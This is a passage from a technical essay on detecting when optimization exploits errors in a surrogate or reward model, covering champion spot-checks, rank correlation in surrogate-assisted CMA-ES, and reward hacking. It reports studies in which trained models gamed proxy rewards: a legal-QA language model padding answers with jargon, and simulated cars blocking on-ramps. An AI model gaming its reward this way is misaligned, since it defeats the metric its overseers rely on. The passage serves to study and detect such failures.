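If a champion check passes, the champion's true score was roughly what the surrogate predicted. The pool may still have contained a much better candidate that the surrogate scored low. Detecting this requires a different test, which I will call a *champion comparison*. We measure the champion of one pool and one fresh random candidate with the true metric, and record whether the fresh candidate is better by more than a tolerance ε.

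If fresh candidates win such comparisons at a rate r, the probability that a pool of N contains a candidate better than its champion by more than ε is at most N × r. Suppose a pool contains such a candidate. Removing it leaves the champion unchanged, because the removed candidate was not the champion. It can then be treated as a fresh candidate compared with the champion of a separate pool, which is what the comparison measures. Any of the N members could be the better one, which gives the factor of N.

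For pools of 100 and a 1% limit, r must therefore be below 0.01%. Showing this takes 29,956 rounds without a win for the fresh candidate. Each round takes two measurements, so the total is 59,912 measurements, about 200 times as many as it takes to show that champions are rarely overrated.

Ma and Zhao prove that the number of measurements any test needs grows at least in proportion to N/ρ. A valuable candidate may be hidden among thousands that the surrogate scores equally low, and only measurement can find it. With the numbers above, however, the proof guarantees a minimum of only about 1,100 measurements, so a test with the same scaling but a considerably smaller constant factor may exist.

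The champion comparison also has a flaw, which they acknowledge. A fresh candidate sometimes beats the champion even though the surrogate would also have scored it highest. With a perfect surrogate, no ties and ε = 0, the fresh candidate is the best of the N candidates involved with probability 1/N, so the bound N × r is 100% even though the surrogate makes no mistakes. A positive ε lowers the bound by an amount that depends on the problem. For a perfect surrogate, the bound was 3.7% on one of their synthetic problems and 73% on another. This can be fixed by counting only the wins of fresh candidates that the surrogate scored below the champion. The fix needs no extra measurements, and the argument for the bound still holds.

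A weaker guarantee is often enough. If you measure 120 champions, each from its own pool, and take the twelfth-lowest value, you can be 95% confident that at least 80% of future champions will reach that value. This *value floor* requires no assumption about the surrogate, since a poor surrogate gets a low floor. If the measurements are noisy, lowering the floor by about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise preserves the guarantee for 75% of champions.

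### Tests on problems with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested these checks on the 432 surrogates mentioned earlier. The candidates came from three design problems: 1,152 settings for a boosted-tree model, 576 settings for a support-vector machine, and 15,625 small neural networks from NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark that records how accurately each network classifies images. The true values came from training the models.

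On each problem, they fitted six types of surrogate with three amounts of training data and four random seeds. They did this once with representative data and once with data from only the worse half of the candidates, to simulate a designer who has never seen a very good design. For each surrogate they measured *regret*, the true value lost by accepting the surrogate's top-ranked candidate from a pool of 100 instead of the best one. The table shows the rank correlation between each diagnostic and regret.

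| Problem and training data | R² | Random pairs | Champion comparison | Same, 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, representative | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees, worse half | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Support-vector, representative | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support-vector, worse half | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Neural networks, representative | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
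| Neural networks, worse half | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The champion comparison comes close to measuring regret directly, so some of its advantage is built in. The failure of R² is more informative, because R² was a fair guide on the two smaller problems but a poor one on the neural networks, and its value alone did not show which case applied. The champion comparison still did better than R² in all six conditions with 120 rounds, or 240 measurements.

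The "random pairs" column shows how often the surrogate reverses the order of two randomly drawn candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. This rate can understate failures that occur only when two rare kinds of candid

 appear together. Suppose 1% of candidates are excellent, another 1% are worthless but have the highest scores, and the surrogate ranks everything else correctly. Only one ordered pair in 10,000 is then a serious reversal. But a pool of 100 candidates contains both kinds about 40% of the time, and the surrogate then picks a worthless one.

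A random check may reveal little about how often an individual surrogate's champion is overrated. The two linear surrogates with opposite outcomes, mentioned earlier, came from the support-vector problem and were built the same way from the same kind of training data. Random checks found 24.7% of candidates overrated for one and 25.2% for the other, too small a difference to tell them apart. On the boosted-tree problem, ten linear surrogates built the same way each overrated between 28% and 33% of candidates. In pools of 1,000, the champion was overrated nearly every time for four of them, less than 1% of the time for five, and 13% of the time for one.

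Random checks can also make a safe surrogate look unsafe. One conservative model overrated 4.8% of candidates, hundreds of times the 0.01% that a random check would have to establish, yet none of its champions were overrated. Neither the type of surrogate nor its record on another problem reliably predicts the outcome, so the check has to be run on the surrogate in use and repeated after every refit.

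Some signs of trouble can be checked without any measurements. One is how far the champion's score exceeds the highest value in the training data. Among 60 linear surrogates, this margin separated the bad ones from the rest almost perfectly. It was useless for 60 boosted-tree surrogates, but only seven of those were bad, too few for a firm conclusion.

A further experiment compared checks on random candidates with checks on champions, using 120 measurements for each. The random check used conformal prediction, a standard method that subtracts a margin from every score so that about 80% of random candidates have a true value at least as high as their adjusted score. This roughly held for random candidates, of which between 12% and 23% fell short. Among the champions of pools of 100, the share that fell short ranged from 0% to 99% across 16 surrogates. With value floors based on 120 measured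 champions, between 4% and 15% of champions fell short.

### When the metric or the candidates change

A check applies to only one combination of surrogate, candidate source and true metric. Ma and Zhao tested what happens when the metric changes. They fitted twelve surrogates to the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images, and used 120 measurements to set a value floor for each surrogate. All twelve floors held, with 3% to 10% of champions falling below them, against a limit of 20%. They then replaced the true metric with accuracy on each of two other image sets and set 24 new floors, again with 120 measurements each, all of which held.

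This shows that repeating the check works and takes no more resources than the first time. It is weaker evidence that the check would catch a harmful change, because the change here was mild. The old and new metrics ranked the networks almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.97, and the surrogates' choices remained good under all three metrics.

Another test changed the source of candidates by mixing in more weak networks. The worst-case bound became useless once about 3% of the candidate distribution had shifted, but no old floor broke its 20% limit until about 20% had shifted. At a 39% shift, as many as 27% of champions fell below the old floor. New floors held in all 48 cases. Optimization against a surrogate is likely to be a harsher test, because it moves outputs towards high surrogate scores, including mistaken ones, whereas weak candidates seldom become champions.

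Whatever has changed, only measured values of the true metric can renew a spot-check. Suppose candidate A is worth 0 and candidate B is worth 1, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. A procedure that records predictions as if they were measurements will accumulate apparent evidence for A and eventually select it without measuring either candidate.

### Labels or checks

Each measurement can help either train the surrogate or check it. Ma and Zhao studied how to divide measurements between the two, using synthetic problems with 12,000 candidates. They wanted to guarantee that the search would miss a clearly better candidate in at most 10% of pools of 100. Champion comparisons for this guarantee required at least 5,990 measurements, however good the surrogate was. On the harder of two otherwise similar problems, the smallest total was 600 training labels plus 6,742 measurements for checking.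 With fewer than 400 labels, no amount of checking was enough. By contrast, a guarantee against overrated champions, or a value floor, took about 250 measurements regardless of training set size.

The choice of which candidates to label for training also mattered. Labelling those with the highest predicted scores, as a search for the best design normally would, required 1,800 labels, compared with 600 for random selection. Showing that no better design was missed requires the surrogate to be accurate in the regions it scores low too, and labels from the top of its ranking provide little information about those regions.

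To test how to repair a surrogate that has failed a check, Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions, overestimated some of them by twice the tolerance, and then corrected predictions in batches that doubled in size. Correcting from the highest predicted score down restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting at random did not restore it in any case within 6,400. The damaged surrogate was right about everything except the overestimates, so there was nothing to learn from correcting other predictions. Real surrogates usually have both overestimates and errors elsewhere, which is a reason to use some labels on champions and some on randomly chosen outputs.

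### From choosing to training

These guarantees cover a single choice from a pool, so they apply directly to best-of-n, where the n responses are the pool. Gradient training has no pool, but the main idea of measuring the outputs that optimization has favoured still applies. Every output of a partly trained model f has been favoured in this way, so whoever runs the training can run the current f on random inputs and measure the results with the true metric. If none of 299 outputs is overrated, then at 95% confidence fewer than 1% of that model's outputs are. Testing the surrogate on a random sample of examples collected before optimization began would be misleading.

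The result holds only for the version of f that produced the outputs. For a language model that samples its responses, the rate of overrated outputs can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new response distributions, which is at most √(KL/2). With a KL divergence of 0.02, the rate could rise from 1% to as much as 11%. For a denoiser, which gives one fixed output for each recording, an update can change every output slightly, which makes the bound useless. In practice the checks have to continue throughout training, which raises the problem of repeated testing.

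A clean check doesn't show that the next update will help, because the check compares values, while the update depends on the surrogate's slope. Ma and Zhao leave open how to certify a single improvement step. Their theory does cover choosing among a fixed set of saved models by measured performance, which is often the more useful decision. Someone who saves a copy of f every thousand steps and measures e on the same inputs for each copy can identify the best one without trusting the surrogate.

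When the score has no unit, as with a reward model, "overrated by more than 0.2" has no meaning, but comparisons still work. A person can judge whether the current model's response to a prompt is better than the starting model's, then compare that judgement with the reward model's ranking of the same two responses.

### A second surrogate as a stand-in

If nobody can measure the true metric during optimization, a second surrogate trained on different data may give some warning of drift. The model is never optimized against the second surrogate, so exploiting errors unique to the first should not raise the model's score on the second.

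Renz and colleagues (2019) tried this in drug design in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe the experiment in detail in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. It used three public datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, with each molecule labelled as active or inactive against a particular protein. Renz and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained three random forest classifiers, which score a molecule by the share of decision trees that classify it as active. They trained the first two on the same half with different random seeds, and the third on the other half. They then used three different algorithms to design molecules that would score highly on the first classifier.

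The first classifier's score rose throughout, while the scores from the other two reached much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were exploiting quirks of one classifier and its data, and they recommended ending optimization when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin and colleagues objected that the classifiers might have disagreed from the start. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives to get more examples, and compared the classifiers' scores on these molecules before any optimization. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on a control classifier trained on the other half of the data. Even selecting ordinary molecules for high scores would therefore have produced a gap. They then used the held-out molecules to predict the range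 of control scores at each stage of optimization, and the actual control scores did not fall below that range.

That last test was lenient. Langevin and colleagues compared curves averaged over many molecules with a predicted range that was meant to contain 95% of individual molecules. An average can be well below its expected value and still lie inside such a range. They accept that some exploitation may have taken place.

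Their second experiment is more persuasive. They constructed two cases in which the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules. In one, they split similar molecules evenly between the halves, and in the other, they used larger forests with less detailed trees. When they ran the same three algorithms, the gap almost disappeared. But they also started the algorithms from held-out molecules of the same dataset instead of a random sample from a large database, which may also have narrowed the gap.

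The two sides dispute the cause of the gap but agree that the first classifier's high scores were unreliable. To detect drift, the disagreement between the two surrogates should therefore be measured before optimization, separately for low-scoring and high-scoring outputs. A gap that is already large among the high scorers is a reason to improve the surrogate before starting. During the run, only a gap larger than that baseline is evidence of drift. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists "surrogate misalignment" among the persistent failures of generative molecular design.

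Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to language models. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of them. The two reward models' scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

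Holding back data makes the first surrogate worse, especially when there is little data to begin with. Under the square-root formula of Aouad and colleagues, training on 50,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 lowers the highest achievable gain by only about 3%. Halving a set of 842 molecules, of which a few dozen are active, does much more harm.

Comparing two surrogates also cannot reveal errors that they share. Write the two scores as ê₁ = e + s + u₁ and ê₂ = e + s + u₂, where s is the shared error and u₁ and u₂ are the separate ones. The difference between the scores is u₁ − u₂, so s cancels out however large it is. Surrogates that use the same kind of model, the same description of each output and data from the same source are likely to share much of their error. Where Langevin and colleagues' classifiers agreed throughout, one of the algorithms still produced molecules that no chemist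 would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

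## Rank correlation along the training trajectory

Measuring the true metric on a few dozen current outputs also shows whether the surrogate still puts them in the right order. *Kendall's tau* summarizes this in one number by comparing every pair of outputs. A pair is *concordant* if the surrogate and the true metric agree on which output is better, and *discordant* if they disagree. For n outputs without ties,

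τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five denoised recordings:

| Recording | Real PESQ | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| D | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The surrogate orders eight of the ten pairs correctly but wrongly puts B above A and D above C, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of discordant pairs is (1 − τ)/2, here 20%. Since τ depends only on order, it also suits reward models, whose scores have no unit.

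Edit distance needs more care because it takes whole-number values, so many outputs tie. The usual correction replaces the denominator with

√(N − N₁) · √(N − N₂)

where N is the number of pairs, N₁ the number that tie on the true metric and N₂ the number that tie on the surrogate. This can make a perfect surrogate look poor. If a recognizer transcribes 86% of words correctly, as the one in the FEDS experiments did, about 74% of pairs tie at distance zero. A surrogate whose scores never tie then cannot exceed a tau of about √0.26, or 0.51, even if it orders every other pair correctly. It is simpler to leave out the pairs that tie on the true metric.

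### When order is enough

Some optimizers use only the ranking of candidate designs. The best known is CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a gradient-free method that keeps a Gaussian distribution over possible designs. It draws a population from this distribution, ranks the population by the true function, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best-ranked designs. A design's influence on this update depends only on its rank. If a surrogate ranks the population correctly, CMA-ES therefore makes the same update as it would with the true function, however wrong the surrogate's values are.

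This is why researchers who combine CMA-ES with surrogates measure how well the surrogate ranks candidates and largely ignore its squared error. *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* (Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) cites earlier work in which squared error correlated poorly with a surrogate's ability to select the right candidates. However, an optimizer that uses only rankings can at best converge linearly, meaning each step shrinks the remaining distance to the optimum by a roughly constant factor. *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (2025) presents a method that converges faster than linearly on smooth convex problems.

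Gradient training follows the surrogate's slope, so correct ranking is not enough. The rippled surrogate described earlier would misdirect training even though its tau is nearly perfect.

A batch also usually contains outputs for different inputs, and tau can be high because the surrogate's scores track input difficulty alone. Suppose a denoiser's outputs for ten recordings have true scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 2.8. An update improves each score by 0.05, but the surrogate scores every old version 0.05 higher than the new one. These 20 outputs form 190 pairs, and the surrogate reverses only the ten that compare two versions of the same recording. Tau is therefore 0.89, even though training against this surrogate would undo every improvement.

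To avoid this, one can compute tau separately for each input, from several outputs for that input, and average the results. This is easy with language models, which can write many responses to one prompt. It also matches how GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method, uses rewards. For each group of responses to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards therefore has no effect, but stretching them unevenly changes the result even when their order stays the same. Because tau depends only on order, it captures most but not all of the reward information GRPO uses.

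### Measuring until the order is good enough

In *lq-CMA-ES*, tau determines how many candidates to measure. Hansen (2019), in *A Global Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*, introduced this version of the algorithm, named after its linear-quadratic surrogate. In each generation, the program

1. draws a new population from the current distribution;
2. evaluates at least one candidate with the true function and adds the result to the surrogate's data;
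3. computes tau between the surrogate and the true function on recently evaluated points;
4. ranks the population by the surrogate if tau is above a threshold;
5. otherwise evaluates more of the population and returns to step 3.

The batches grow, taking the total number of candidates evaluated from 1 to 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. If tau never passes the threshold, the program evaluates the whole population, and the generation proceeds as in ordinary CMA-ES. Users can change the threshold, which is commonly given as 0.85 and allows 7.5% of pairs to be discordant at that value.

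The surrogate is deliberately simple. According to the documentation of the CMA-ES software, it needs only three evaluations to start. It is linear at first, then adds a squared term for each variable, and finally adds the products of different variables. The program never returns a score better than the best one it has measured, so it cannot report an overoptimistic estimate as a new best.

In Hansen's sample run on the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley, the search reached its target after 942 generations of ten candidates. It used 1,214 true evaluations, or about 1.3 per generation. Evaluating every candidate in those generations would have taken 9,420, though a search without the surrogate might have needed a different number of generations.

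At 1.3 evaluations per generation, tau is calculated mostly from points from earlier generations, but a large error can still lower it quickly. Suppose the program uses the latest 15 points, and the surrogate orders the first 14 perfectly but ranks the newest point last when it is actually the best. Then 14 of the 105 pairs are discordant and tau falls to 0.73, so the program takes more measurements. If the surrogate misplaces the newest point by only seven ranks, tau is still 0.87 and the search continues.

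### How long to use a surrogate

Loshchilov and colleagues used ranking error to decide how long to search without any measurements. Their algorithm, *s\*ACM-ES*, fits a surrogate directly to the order of past candidates, ignoring their values. It runs CMA-ES on the surrogate alone for n̂ generations, then runs one generation with the true function. The share of discordant pairs in that new generation, Err_new, updates a running average and sets the lifetime of the next surrogate:

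Err ← 0.8 Err + 0.2 Err_new

n̂ = 20 × (0.45 − Err)/0.45, rounded down

The search uses a perfect surrogate for 20 generations and one with a steady error of 0.1 for 15. The surrogate reached about that error on a ten-dimensional test problem. If the error is 0.45 or more, which corresponds to a tau of 0.1 or less, the search skips the next surrogate and uses only the true function.

This is a good check for drift because it tests the surrogate on points that the search reached by following it, but that it has not yet trained on. Computing tau after refitting would overstate how well the surrogate ranks new points, because it would already have trained on their true scores.

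The running average makes the rule slow to react. Suppose the error has been steady at 0.1 and the surrogate suddenly becomes no better than chance, so that the error jumps to 0.5 and stays there. The average rises to 0.18, then 0.24, then 0.30, and the formula gives surrogate lifetimes of 12, 9, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 generations, and then zero. The search therefore follows random rankings for 38 generations after the first bad measurement. Using only the latest error would stop this at once, but that error is noisy because a single generation is small.

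On test functions with a single optimum, s\*ACM-ES needed between a third and a half as many true evaluations as the same optimizer without a surrogate. On functions with many local optima, it did as well or sometimes better, but the gain was smaller. The best lifetime varied widely between problems. On the Attractive Sector function, any use of the surrogate misled the search, so the best lifetime was zero.

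Later algorithms keep the idea but use different thresholds. Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, use a group of five neural networks as the surrogate and measure tau on each newly evaluated generation before retraining. They allow four generations without measurements when tau is at least 0.75, three when it is at least 0.60, one when it is at least 0.45, and none when it is lower. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (2017) converts tau to the error (1 − τ)/2 and uses an error threshold of 0.5, equivalent to a tau of 0, chosen after trying several settings.

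At a steady tau of 0.7, lq-CMA-ES would therefore take more measurements, while Zim and Holeňa's rule would allow three generations without any and s\*ACM-ES would allow 13. These algorithms use different surrogates and respond differently to a poor result, so their thresholds are not directly comparable, and none is a general standard for a good surrogate.

CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, but their values can still help a surrogate learn that order. Fitting the surrogate only to ranks protects it from transformations of the true function. Cubing every score, for example, changes nothing for CMA-ES but makes a quadratic function much harder to fit with a quadratic surrogate. Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues (2025) tested a linear-quadratic surrogate fitted to ranks in *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*. With a few exceptions, it beat CMA-ES without a surrogate,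 but it did not match lq-CMA-ES. A version with two surrogates, one fitted to ranks and one to the original values, matched or exceeded lq-CMA-ES on transformed problems.

### What a high tau guarantees

For years, only experience supported the use of tau. Akimoto (2022), in *Monotone Improvement of Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms with a Surrogate Function*, then proved that a high enough tau guarantees progress on average for a family of ranking-based optimizers that includes a simplified CMA-ES.

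Let θ now stand for the parameters of the distribution that candidates come from, and J(θ) for the average true score of those candidates, where lower is better. The tau in the theorem is the probability that two fresh candidates from this distribution form a concordant pair, minus the probability that they form a discordant one. Akimoto makes three assumptions:

- J is smooth, in the sense that a quadratic function limits how fast it can rise.
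- Neither the true function nor the surrogate produces ties, except with probability zero.
- Updates based on the true ranking make at least some minimum progress, wherever the search stands.

An update based on the surrogate's ranking then lowers J on average, provided the step is small enough and

L · √((1 − τ)/2) · ‖∇J‖ < |∇J · Δ|

Here Δ is the average update under the true ranking, so the right side is the rate at which correct updates improve J. On the left, ‖∇J‖ is the steepness of J, measured relative to the distribution's scale, and L is the maximum rate at which a candidate's weight in the update changes with its rank.

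The left side bounds the progress lost to wrong rankings. A candidate's weight depends on the fraction of other candidates that rank above it. Replacing the true function with the surrogate changes this fraction, on average, by no more than the share of discordant pairs. Multiplying by L bounds the resulting change in weight, and multiplying by ‖∇J‖ bounds the lost progress. The search still improves if this loss is smaller than the gain from a correct update. The closer the loss is to the gain, the smaller the steps must be.

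For some problems, no threshold below 1 is enough. In some regions of the search, even correct updates may make very little progress relative to the steepness of J. If the ratio |∇J · Δ| / ‖∇J‖ can come arbitrarily close to zero, any fixed nonzero share of discordant pairs is too large in some region, and the guarantee holds only if the surrogate orders every pair correctly.

On bowl-shaped (convex quadratic) functions, a fixed threshold below 1 does work. Akimoto's value is

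1 − M²/(9L²)

where M is half the average difference in weight between two random candidates. This threshold is very strict. Expressed as fractions of the population, two random ranks differ by 1/3 on average, so the weights differ by at most L/3 on average and M is at most L/6. The threshold is therefore at least 1 − 1/324, or 0.997, however one chooses the weights. That allows one discordant pair in 648. In a population of ten, a single discordant pair already lowers tau to 0.96.

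Akimoto suspects that the constants are stricter than necessary, and lq-CMA-ES succeeds at lower values, which suggests the same. The theorem supports checking the surrogate's ranking of the current candidates, but it does not justify 0.85 or any other threshold in use. It also covers only tau over the whole sampling distribution, which in practice people must estimate from a small sample, and it does not apply to gradient training.

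A surrogate can produce the correct update even when its tau is low. Suppose the update gives equal weight to the best three of ten candidates and none to the rest. A surrogate that picks the right three but reverses the order within them and within the other seven gets 21 pairs right and 24 wrong, for a tau of −0.07, yet it produces the correct update. Akimoto describes this kind of case and proposes measuring the Pearson correlation between the weights that the two rankings assign, which is 1 in this example. Akimoto proves a similar guarantee for this measure but leaves testing it in practice to future work.

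### Cases that mislead tau

Tau gives every pair equal weight, so it can stay high despite the error that optimization is most likely to exploit. Suppose a surrogate orders 30 outputs perfectly, except that it ranks first the output that is worst by the true metric. Only the 29 pairs that include that output are discordant, out of 435, so tau is 0.87, above the usual threshold for lq-CMA-ES. With n outputs, the same error gives a tau of 1 − 4/n, which rises with sample size and reaches 0.96 at 100 outputs.

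How much harm this does depends on the optimizer. Best-of-n would return the worst output every time. In Hansen's sample run, the top-ranked candidate had 45% of the weight in setting the centre of the next distribution, so ranking the wrong candidate first would matter a great deal there too. But that population had only ten candidates, and the same mistake gives a tau of 0.6 if all ten have been measured.

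Giving more weight to pairs near the top can reduce the problem. The error formula of Loshchilov and colleagues allows such weights, but they set them all to 1 when measuring error. They did weight the surrogate's training, penalizing mistakes among the best candidates much more heavily. Whatever the weights, measuring a few champions alongside tau is a more direct test.

Small samples cause a different problem. If the surrogate's order has nothing to do with the true one, tau averages zero with a standard deviation of

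√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For a surrogate that ranks outputs at random, the standard deviation of tau is 0.25 with 10 outputs, 0.13 with 30 and 0.07 with 100. With ten outputs, such a surrogate reaches a tau of at least 0.45 about once in 28 checks, and Zim and Holeňa's rule would then allow at least one generation without measurements. A good surrogate can also look bad by chance. If its tau over all possible outputs is 0.6, the estimate from ten outputs can have a standard deviation of up to 0.36. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 between two small batches is therefore weak evidence of drift. Averaging over several batches gives a steadier estimate but causes the delay described above.

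Disagreement between people also limits how high tau can go. For InstructGPT, the agreement rates given earlier correspond to a tau of 0.45 between labelers and 0.39 between the reward models and new labelers. No reward model could reach 0.85 against single human judgements of this kind, so its tau has to be compared with its own value at the start of training.

Tau can also fall without any change in the surrogate's accuracy, simply because the outputs have become more alike. If true values have a Gaussian spread of s and the surrogate adds independent Gaussian errors with spread σ, then

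τ = (2/π) arctan(s/σ)

With σ fixed at 0.1, tau is 0.87 when s is 0.5, 0.50 when s is 0.1, and 0.13 when s is 0.02. A fall like this is expected late in training, when most outputs are about equally good. The reversals are nearly harmless, because choosing the worse of two outputs that differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01. But the surrogate no longer ranks these outputs reliably, so further selection among them mostly follows its errors. Plotting the spread of the true values beside tau helps distinguish this fall from real drift. One can also count only pairs whose true values differ by more than some tolerance, as Ma and Zhao did when they compared random pairs.

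Rank correlation on a fixed reference set cannot detect drift while the surrogate is frozen. Suppose someone sets aside 500 labelled outputs and computes Kendall's tau on them every thousand steps. The surrogate's scores and the true values for those outputs never change, so tau stays the same throughout training, however much the trained model changes. A fixed set can show whether refitting has damaged the surrogate, but detecting drift requires measuring the true metric on the model's current outputs.

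### Correlation within a batch and over time

All the values of tau so far compare outputs from roughly the same stage of training. One can also compare stages by recording the average surrogate score and average true score at each checkpoint and correlating the two series. This shows whether the two averages rise and fall together, which is closer to what overoptimization means.

Rank correlation can be high within a batch and low along the training trajectory, or the reverse. In the earlier example where ê = e², tau within a batch was 1, but the averages of ê and e moved in opposite directions. A surrogate that cannot rank the outputs of one batch may still reflect the large improvement between the first checkpoint and the last.

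Correlation over time is slow to reveal a turning point. If the surrogate's average rises steadily while the true average rises and then falls at the same rate, the correlation in a moving window of 20 checkpoints is still positive just after the peak. It reaches zero only about ten checkpoints later, when the peak is in the middle of the window. Plotting the true averages, which this calculation already requires, shows the fall sooner.

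An experiment on legal questions illustrates how a rolling correlation can be hard to interpret. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train the open language model Qwen3-8B on questions from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. The reward was a hand-written formula, not a learned surrogate. It was based on counts of legal citations and jargon and on the length of the response. Whether the answer was right did not affect the reward.

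Over 476 training steps, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.072. Accuracy fell mainly because the share of responses with a readable answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit. Among the roughly 35 questions it still answered, the model was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. Sahoo and Shenk did one run and did not test the trained model with a higher limit, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to avoid answering or ran out of space.

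The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Its Pearson correlation with the reward formula, computed over a moving window of 128 responses, stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.020. With 128 responses, chance alone gives the correlation a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero.

This shows that the formula was a poor guide to correctness, but it does not show drift, because the correlation was poor from the start. Each training step used 32 responses, so the window covered only four steps. Although the window moved along with training, it mostly compared responses to different prompts at the same stage, and it could not track the slow divergence between the two averages.

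The choice of true reward also hid much of the collapse. Before training, the model answered 50% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% incorrectly, for an average of 0.03. The drop in average reward was small because the model lost nearly all its wrong answers along with nearly all its correct ones. Plain accuracy showed the problem much earlier. On 84 held-out questions, it fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, when nine-tenths of the training remained.

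Sahoo and Shenk also calculated a "regret gap", the rise in the reward formula minus a scaled version of the rise in the true reward. They set the scale from the first tenth of training, assuming the two rewards moved together then. This assumption failed here, so the final gap of 1.1 is hard to interpret as a measure of drift. The method is better suited to a surrogate that starts out well correlated with the true metric.

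### Reward hacking as a loss of correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* using the initial correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This correlation is measured on the states and actions produced by a base policy, which here is the model before optimization against the surrogate. A reward function is a *correlated proxy* if its Pearson correlation r with the true reward is above zero on those states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

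The first condition excludes functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximizing that function also makes things worse, but it wouldn't be called hacking. The reward formula in the legal experiment hardly qualifies as a correlated proxy either, because its correlation is near zero. The second condition sets a clear threshold, because ending up below the starting point is worse than not optimizing.

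One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Optimizing average speed taught the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their behaviour contained no information about it.

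In five settings, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but that optimizing the proxy without restraint broke the correlation and lowered the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Setting | Base policy | Optimized for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
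| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the language-model case, a larger reward model served as the true reward, much as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Several of the other proxies were hand-written and deliberately incomplete. The insulin proxy, for instance, put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. These hand-written proxies are harsher tests than a surrogate trained to imitate the whole true metric.

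An alarm based on this definition of reward hacking would go off late. Overoptimization begins when the true metric passes its peak, but the definition is met only when the true metric falls below its starting value. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, this happens at twice the peak's distance from the initial policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far an initial correlation can be relied on. Let G be the rise in the proxy's average reward since the start and T the rise in the true average, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

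T ≥ (1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) χ²))

χ² measures how far the outputs have moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when outputs that used to be rare become common. The formula applies only if the new policy never produces an output that was impossible under the base policy.

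The guarantee weakens quickly under best-of-n sampling, where χ² is exactly n²/(2n − 1) − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the surrogate's scores are Gaussian. With n = 4, the true metric must have risen by at least 0.44 standard deviations, and with n = 16 by at least 0.19. The bound is negative from n = 22 onwards, and at n = 100 it allows a fall of 2.1 standard deviations. If the errors were also Gaussian and independent of the true values, the true metric would have risen by 2.0. The bound is so much lower because it covers the worst surrogate with the same initial correlation.

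A positive bound guarantees that the true metric has improved. Computing the bound requires no new measurements of that metric, because r comes from outputs that existed before optimization. Estimating χ² can be difficult for a model trained by reinforcement learning, because a few outputs that have become thousands of times more likely can dominate the average. Once the bound turns negative, the initial correlation no longer guarantees anything about the current outputs, and only new measurements can show whether the surrogate still ranks them correctly.

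## Ensemble disagreement as a warning

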